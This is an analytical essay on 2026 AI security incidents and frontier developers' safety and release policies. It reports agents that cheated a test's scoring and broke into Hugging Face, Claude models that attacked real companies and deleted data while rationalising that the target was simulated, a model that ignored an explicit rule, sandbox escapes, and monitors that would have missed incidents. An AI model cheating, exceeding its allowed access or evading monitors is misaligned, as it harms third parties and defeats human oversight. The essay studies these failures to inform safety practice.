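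The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the right answers by cheating. They thought the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed that the agents used four accounts on other services. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence and stopped the intrusion. It announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

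OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI also had an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later concluded that the current version of that monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

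OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It now requires the reasoning monitor whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

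In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger isolation. The company had tested it by having its best models attack it, and the models found new routes to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, because the incident had shown that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

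Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, so they didn't assess the safeguards or the planned repairs. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

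### Four intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

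All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so they could get online without breaking out of the test environment.

| Model | What happened | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
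| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | It reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | It broke into a company unrelated to the test | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

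Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations affected in the July cases. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, since the company had told the models that nothing they could reach was real. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

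Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no evidence that the models tried to conceal anything or had a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but its revised account is more believable because it is less flattering than the first. METR has also agreed to investigate.

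These four cases don't include the test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took action against real people and organisations.

### What the tests revealed

The most serious of these incidents involved models more capable than any open-weight model available at the time. The best open-weight model in AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released between November and February. Even GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, completed only 130 ExploitGym tasks in a timed test, while Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

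Researchers could see milder problems in open-weight models. Kimi K3, for example, got onto the internet during a British test. But researchers couldn't have learned from Kimi K3 how Mythos 5 would behave when working unsupervised on a hacking task for many hours.

Knowing about a fault gives a developer a chance to fix it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might do so less often on real systems. Still, 30% is high for a behaviour that Anthropic was trying to remove, and the company calls the rate concerning.

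Anthropic also looked for causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Any developer can look for flawed training environments, including one that publishes its models' weights.

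But the warning has to come early to be useful. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. By then GLM-5.2, which is about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks, had been available to download for around two months. A warning about how a closed model of similar ability had behaved could have helped people running GLM-5.2.

Tests like these may also provoke behaviour that customers would almost never see. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

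But the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised channels during training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did something their users didn't want. The hacking tests probably exaggerate how often models misbehave, but the faults they revealed seem to be real.

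### When the test does the damage

The break-in at Hugging Face happened because OpenAI was testing its own models. Hacking tests are unusually likely to cause such accidents because testers turn off safeguards, set tasks that may have no solution, and run them thousands of times.

In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a company that made 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The chance for any particular test could be much higher or lower, because accidents cluster where somebody has set up an environment badly, as happened here.

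The same problem affects the earlier example, in which testing cut a developer's yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If the tests are so badly isolated that they have more than about a 1% chance a year of causing an equally serious accident, the developer would be better off without them.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and added software that blocks attempts to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to tell the model what it must not do. Under the new rules, testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement is false if someone has left the environment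 connected by mistake.

The additional layers can fail too. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation and so missed the incident. But the software that blocks actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Stopping the tests wouldn't make the models safe. OpenAI's research model had already got onto the internet during training, so without the July test the company would still have had a dangerous model on its network and would have known less about it. The incidents are a much stronger argument for better isolation than for fewer tests.

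Lawmakers may be overlooking this source of harm. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of the US Congress cited the incident as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. But the bill was drafted before the incident became public, and it would require developers to report only events outside structured testing, so they might not have to report a similar incident.

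### Open-weight models and their operators

Open-weight models can also act against instructions. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. No rule forbade this, but in separate tests Irregular explicitly told the model not to output remembered code, and it repeatedly output it anyway to reach the correct answers.

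GLM-5.3 broke an explicit rule by reciting remembered code to get the answer. Reciting code harms nobody, so this is far weaker evidence of danger than a break-in. But GLM-5.3 can also complete some of Irregular's simulated attacks, so the consequences could be worse if it ignored a more important rule. Irregular isn't entirely neutral, since it works for Anthropic and built the environments in which Anthropic's four incidents happened. Irregular also found closed models relying on remembered code.

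Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. A company that downloads GLM-5.3 may not have the staff or the inclination to do this. Axios reported that Z.ai did some testing during the two weeks before it published the weights, but those tests can't cover every network on which somebody might run the model.

Open-weight developers also have little chance of finding or stopping an accident after they release a model. Anthropic found its fourth incident in its own stored records, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI could restrict access to the model responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Z.ai has no transcripts from copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines and can't switch those copies off.

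If such failures become common in open-weight models, one closed developer's precautions will address a shrinking share of the total risk. As an invented example, suppose a closed developer averages 0.02 serious accidents a year, and each organisation running an open-weight model averages 0.001.

| Organisations running open-weight models | Expected accidents a year | After the closed developer halves its own risk | Share prevented |
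|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 25% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 4.5% |

The closed developer prevents the same 0.01 accidents in every row, so its testing protects the people its models might harm as much as before. Its accidents may be worse than average if its models are the most capable. That lead is temporary, though. OpenAI expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Nobody has shown whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is as reckless as Mythos 5.

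A government that wants fewer accidents overall would therefore have to regulate the people who run models as well as those who build them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require hosting companies, users, and businesses that deploy models to secure the systems they control. This would put some of the burden on OpenAI's open-weight competitors and their customers, so the company has a commercial reason to support the rules. They would be easier to enforce against hosting companies than against somebody running a model on a private server.

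## Safety policies that depend on what rivals release

Large AI companies have their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Some of these rules let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, so a careless open-weight release could lead other companies to protect their closed models less.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Most of these policies rely on thresholds. The company names an ability that would make severe harm more likely, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it.

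### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development too. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

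The clause on rivals applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for that ability, under these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

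The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, can still allow a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempted misuse and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 25% and still meet the condition. The main obstacle would be showing that overall risk hadn't risen, which depends on how easily criminals could do the same harm with the rival's model.

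A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce separately that this affected the judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

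Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the April changes, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing the new version at all. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

The clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September, and no newer version appears to have come out. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause. It would have to acknowledge doing so publicly, and its August and September statements about its Astra model include no such acknowledgement, even though Z.ai had just released the poorly safeguarded GLM-5.3.

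OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European law. It has no clause about adjusting to rivals, and it sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is above acceptable levels. A release that relied on the clause in its other rules would therefore have to pass this test as well, though OpenAI has a lot of say in what counts as acceptable.

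### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic used to have the strictest-sounding promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all four companies. Like OpenAI, Anthropic promised to stay more careful than that developer.

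In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet.

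The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to take alone. The first group includes its protections against helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic couldn't use a reckless competitor as an excuse to drop them.

Anthropic may go ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models pose the same danger. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the danger from rivals' models is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

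Anthropic still promises to delay if it is about to have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the rewrite broke Anthropic's commitments, and some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, and it is no substitute for a commitment.

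A company can hold back a model even when no rule requires it to. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of concerns about hacking. The current thresholds in its safety policy don't include one for hacking, so the policy probably had little influence on that decision.

Google DeepMind's policy depends more openly on what rivals do. In a passage quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, Google writes that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because some measures have much less social value if only one company takes them. Google may also lower its security level for a model if it is no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

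That test is poorly suited to open-weight models because, without a developer's logs, it would often be hard to show that a model had contributed to serious harm.

Meta has no clause that relaxes its safeguards when a rival releases a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, also changed the wording of its main test. The old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which it arguably couldn't do if a rival's model would serve as well. The new test is whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor, which it can be even if the attacker could have used another model.

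In other ways, Meta loosened its policy. The instruction for a model at the highest risk level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". But if Meta follows its own examples, it will be stricter than most open-weight developers. One example requires a model above the lowest risk level to refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of requests on the BioTIER biology benchmark. None of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection tested refused that many, though they may have safely answered some of the requests they didn't refuse.

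### Misuse and loss of control

All four policies distinguish misuse by people from harm that a model causes by itself, but they make different promises about each.

| Policy | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and vetted access before a High model's release | Separate safeguards against a misaligned model, including for large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability |
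| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintains its current protections against helping with chemical and biological weapons | Reports on its models' behaviour and its monitoring; expects to meet its industry-wide standard but doesn't guarantee it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Thresholds for dangerous uses, including weapons and hacking | Separate thresholds for misalignment |
| Meta, April 2026 | Thresholds for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for losing the ability to test a model before release or monitor it in use |

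A rival's release weakens only the case for safeguards against misuse, so a company should be able to loosen only those in response. But OpenAI's clause covers all the safeguards the company requires for an ability, including those against a misaligned model. Anthropic's procedure for arguments about rivals isn't limited to misuse either.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise should prevent the worst outcome, but a simpler rule would be that a rival's release can never justify weaker protection against loss of control.

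The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses comparisons between models for a narrower purpose. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable risk levels based on what models can do. The Code also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI says it won't consider it necessary to update a qualifying model's safety report at the regular six-month review. As OpenAI describes it, the comparison reduces a company's paperwork but doesn't allow weaker safeguards because a rival has none.

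### Fixed and moving baselines

These policies combine two ways of measuring risk described by the Frontier Model Forum. With a fixed baseline, a company compares every new model with the world at a set date, such as 2023, regardless of what other developers have released since. With a moving baseline, the company applies the marginal-risk approach to its own rules and counts only the risk that the model adds to what is already possible.

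All four companies use a fixed baseline in at least some of the tests that decide whether a model is dangerous:

- OpenAI compares the help that a model gives a novice in biology with the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons assumes a world without generative AI.
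- Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google consider what rivals have released mainly when deciding what to do about a model they have already judged dangerous. A rival's release can affect whether Microsoft judges its own model dangerous in the first place, because Microsoft looks at how much the model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models.

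A fixed baseline holds a company to the same standard every year and doesn't let it use other companies' behavior as an excuse. But it can restrict careful companies without stopping careless ones, even when that restraint no longer prevents much misuse. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to a fixed baseline for long without industry-wide standards.

A moving baseline avoids that problem because it measures what the company's decision would change. Its weakness is "risk creep", the Forum's term for many small increases adding up to a large one. An irresponsible developer can also raise the baseline for everybody with a single release.

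For example, suppose five companies, one after another, each release a model that raises the existing risk of a catastrophe by 10%. If the risk starts at 100 on some scale, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161. Every company can truthfully say that it added only 10%, but the risk is now 61% higher than at the start. After three more such releases, it would be more than double its starting level.

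This example assumes that each model adds a new danger, which often isn't true of misuse. A criminal who already has a good hacking model gains little from another that is no better, so if the last four models were near-copies of the first, the total might stay close to 110. The assumption is more realistic for accidents, because each model can cause its own accidents. Those risks would roughly add rather than multiply, for a total of about 150.

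The example also leaves out defence. If better security cut the total risk by 5% after each release, it would end up about 25% higher instead of 61%.

### Ways to limit the climb

One remedy is a cap on total risk. If the cap were 25% above the starting point, the first two releases in the example would stay under it and the third would exceed it. All five would fit only if each added no more than about 4.6%.

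A cap on the total risk from all developers' models would be hard to run. If two companies' models had already reached the cap, a third company would have to hold back a model that was no more dangerous, which it would probably consider unfair. If the earlier models had open weights, nobody could withdraw them to make room. Someone would also have to measure the total risk, when researchers can barely estimate the risk from one developer's models. A rough cap might work better as a threshold that a company could exceed only if it explained why.

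A more modest remedy is to require a company to announce and justify any relaxation of its safety policy. OpenAI's clause does this, and Anthropic's policy specifies in more detail what the company must publish. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. If every developer did the same, outsiders could at least see the total risk rising. But publication alone wouldn't stop the rise, and each company would still decide for itself whether relaxing its policy was justified.

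The Forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough about their safeguards for others to compare. This would help against a company that wanted weaker standards than its competitors. It would help much less if standards fell across the industry, because the commitment would then require less.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

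A written policy matters only if a company follows it when that is expensive. The best test so far came with Astra, which OpenAI later sold as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

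OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It didn't stop all work on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what happened before and after that announcement:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks; also paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
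| August 7 | Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements |
| August 18 | Many Astra tasks still paused; largest planned reinforcement-learning run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Still holding back some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI dates the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, not from Astra's rating. The pause on Astra work had no single length because each task could resume once OpenAI had moved it to an environment that met the new requirements, including stronger isolation from the internet and other networks. OpenAI also monitored all of Astra's work with tools.

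The large run was for future versions of Astra. On August 18, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote these requirements itself and did not mention any outside approval for the restart in its account.

By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In one test, the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release, with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

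OpenAI published some evidence for that decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with bait systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

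The policy seems to have affected OpenAI's actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI says securing its research caused "great cost and delays". But the company had just had a serious accident, and might have done much of this without a written policy.

OpenAI also interpreted its policy flexibly. Under the policy, if a model has Critical hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued parts of Astra's development. It could argue that the policy allowed this, because it announced stricter controls along with the possible Critical rating and paused any work that didn't meet them.

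In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way, so OpenAI was working out how to handle a Critical model when it already had one, Astra, that might qualify.

Astra also didn't test the clause on rivals, because no open-weight model was known to be as good at hacking when OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some delay while it is ahead of open-weight developers. If they catch up during 2027, as AISI expects, OpenAI will have to decide whether to accept a delay when anyone can download an equivalent model.

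## Whether other developers and governments follow

One company's restraint would achieve much more if other developers copied it. If open-weight developers tested more thoroughly, waited longer before publishing weights or left out dangerous abilities, open-weight models would lag further behind every closed model. Several Chinese developers began doing some of this in the second half of 2026. It is hard to tell whether they were following American companies, responding to their own government, or both.

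### How restraint could spread

The simplest way for safety restrictions to spread is by example, because a second company can copy a procedure that another has already worked out. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai's August announcement of GLM-5.3 echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Z.ai used the term "trusted access" for its plan to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

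Shared tests make a model's dangers harder to ignore. Z.ai published its scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench next to those of closed models, and governments also run their own tests. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Developers who expect outsiders to publish such results have a good reason to run the tests first.

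Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage restraint. A safety researcher praised Z.ai for its delay, but the hacking scores that justified the delay also served as advertising for the model. The Reuters story opened with Z.ai's claim to have nearly matched Mythos 5.

Customers mostly seem to reward openness and fewer refusals. Anthropic has admitted that many Fable 5 users complained about overly broad safeguards. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American. A bank might refuse to buy a model that ignores instructions, since it would suffer from any accident. It has much less reason to care whether criminals can use the same model against somebody else.

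Governments have the most power to spread a practice. They can more easily require one that a company already follows, because they can see how much money and work it takes and the company can't easily say it is impossible. But a government can only enforce a rule on developers within its reach, and in 2026 most of the leading open-weight developers were Chinese.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most developers follow, one that doesn't can make the dangerous ability available to everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Each scientist can publish the discovery alone and wants to do what is best for the world.

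Each scientist estimates the value of publishing with some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody is badly wrong, even though nobody is selfish or careless.

Suppose publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each developer able to publish it has an independent chance of misjudging this. The table gives the chance that at least one of them publishes it.

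| Developers able to publish | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |

If one of five developers in the 10% column rules out publishing altogether, the chance that at least one errs falls from 41% to 34%. If its example and test results also halve the other four developers' chance of error, the overall chance falls to about 19%. In this case, influencing the others lowers the overall chance more than the developer's own restraint does.

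Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before anyone acts, treat others' caution as evidence that their own estimate is too optimistic, or agree to follow a group decision. All of these are easier for scientists in one laboratory than for companies in rival countries.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which makes the real situation worse than the example in that respect. But the curse does damage only when publishing is harmful. Z.ai argues that open access to strong hacking models helps defenders who would otherwise lack them. If that is right, publishing when other developers hold back is beneficial.

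The number of developers who could publish also grows with time. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, people could still have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later. Under the earlier formula, each extra month of lag prevents 7 units of harm, so a ten-week delay would have prevented about 16 units out of 240. For the effect to last, Moonshot and every later developer would have had to hold back too.

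### GPT-2

OpenAI tried to set a norm of this kind in 2019. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and said it would not publish the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and published a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full weights on November 5.

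The gradual release let researchers check for misuse at each stage. A survey by Cornell University researchers found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some developers did follow OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version of GPT-2 and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In its six-month update on August 20, OpenAI said that Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases. It also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size model.

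Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that plenty of others could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. More than five groups had held back, but one release was enough to end the delay, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

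Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The lack of visible misuse supports their view, although the model's weakness probably prevented more harm than the delay did.

Holding back weights for a few months didn't become standard practice. OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and in 2020 it began offering access through its own servers to approved applicants. But large companies did commonly adopt other parts of the experiment, such as testing for misuse before release, sharing a model early with outside researchers and publishing a document about its risks.

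Vetting people before giving them the weights proved much less reliable. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 resembles the GPT-2 release on a smaller scale, and the company used similar wording, which traeai quotes as "a staged approach to release". Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first, then published the weights on August 28, two weeks after announcing the model.

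Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before. He took the change as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. He also described Z.ai's plans as a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", in which openness is an asset.

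The comparison had some substance. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and gave defenders access to the model. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

Others thought the delay changed little. A month after the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and simple tricks usually got past the safeguards it had. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require users to register for their strongest hacking models.

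Z.ai's trusted-access plan has the same weakness. The company can check who uses the sensitive functions on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights gets those functions too. Z.ai also replaced the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 with its own licence, which might deter a company but wouldn't deter a criminal. Before the two weeks were up, it published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence.

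The delay therefore did very little to prevent harm. In the earlier example, two extra weeks of lag would prevent about 3 units out of 240, and only if the safeguards on Z.ai's own service worked well in the meantime. But Z.ai had publicly accepted that an open-weight model can be too dangerous to publish immediately, which makes it harder for the next developer to say that such a delay is impossible or unnecessary.

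### Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek

Moonshot's two releases in 2026 show a clearer change than Z.ai's delay does. British and American government testers reported on July 23 that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive.

In October, Moonshot removed hacking material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and published the results with and without the cuts. Its stated principle for deciding what to publish is that open weights should not push the limits of hacking ability, and it says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

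This rule could give a closed developer's restraint more effect. If open-weight developers count their three months from a closed model's public release, each month the closed developer waits also delays the open-weight models. Taken literally, the rule would keep open-weight models permanently behind a closed model that was never publicly released.

So far the rule is weak. Three months is less than the usual lag of four to seven months, so the rule wouldn't have delayed most releases. As Maier points out, Moonshot's comparison uses an internal test that outsiders can't check. AISI later found K3.1 Pro about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had been on sale for almost five months when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot could still be right about building exploits, which AISI didn't test.

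Moonshot's figures also illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the exploit tasks by 9.5 points, to below that of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, so the best score available from the two models fell by only 4.8 points.

More developers took precautions in December. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and would offer them separately to a few approved Chinese research institutions. MiniMax said M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses and found ways to escape its sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

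Ma's article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. Nobody has shown that MiniMax's restrictions survive retraining. Still, four Chinese developers announced some kind of precaution within four months. In June, by contrast, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web.

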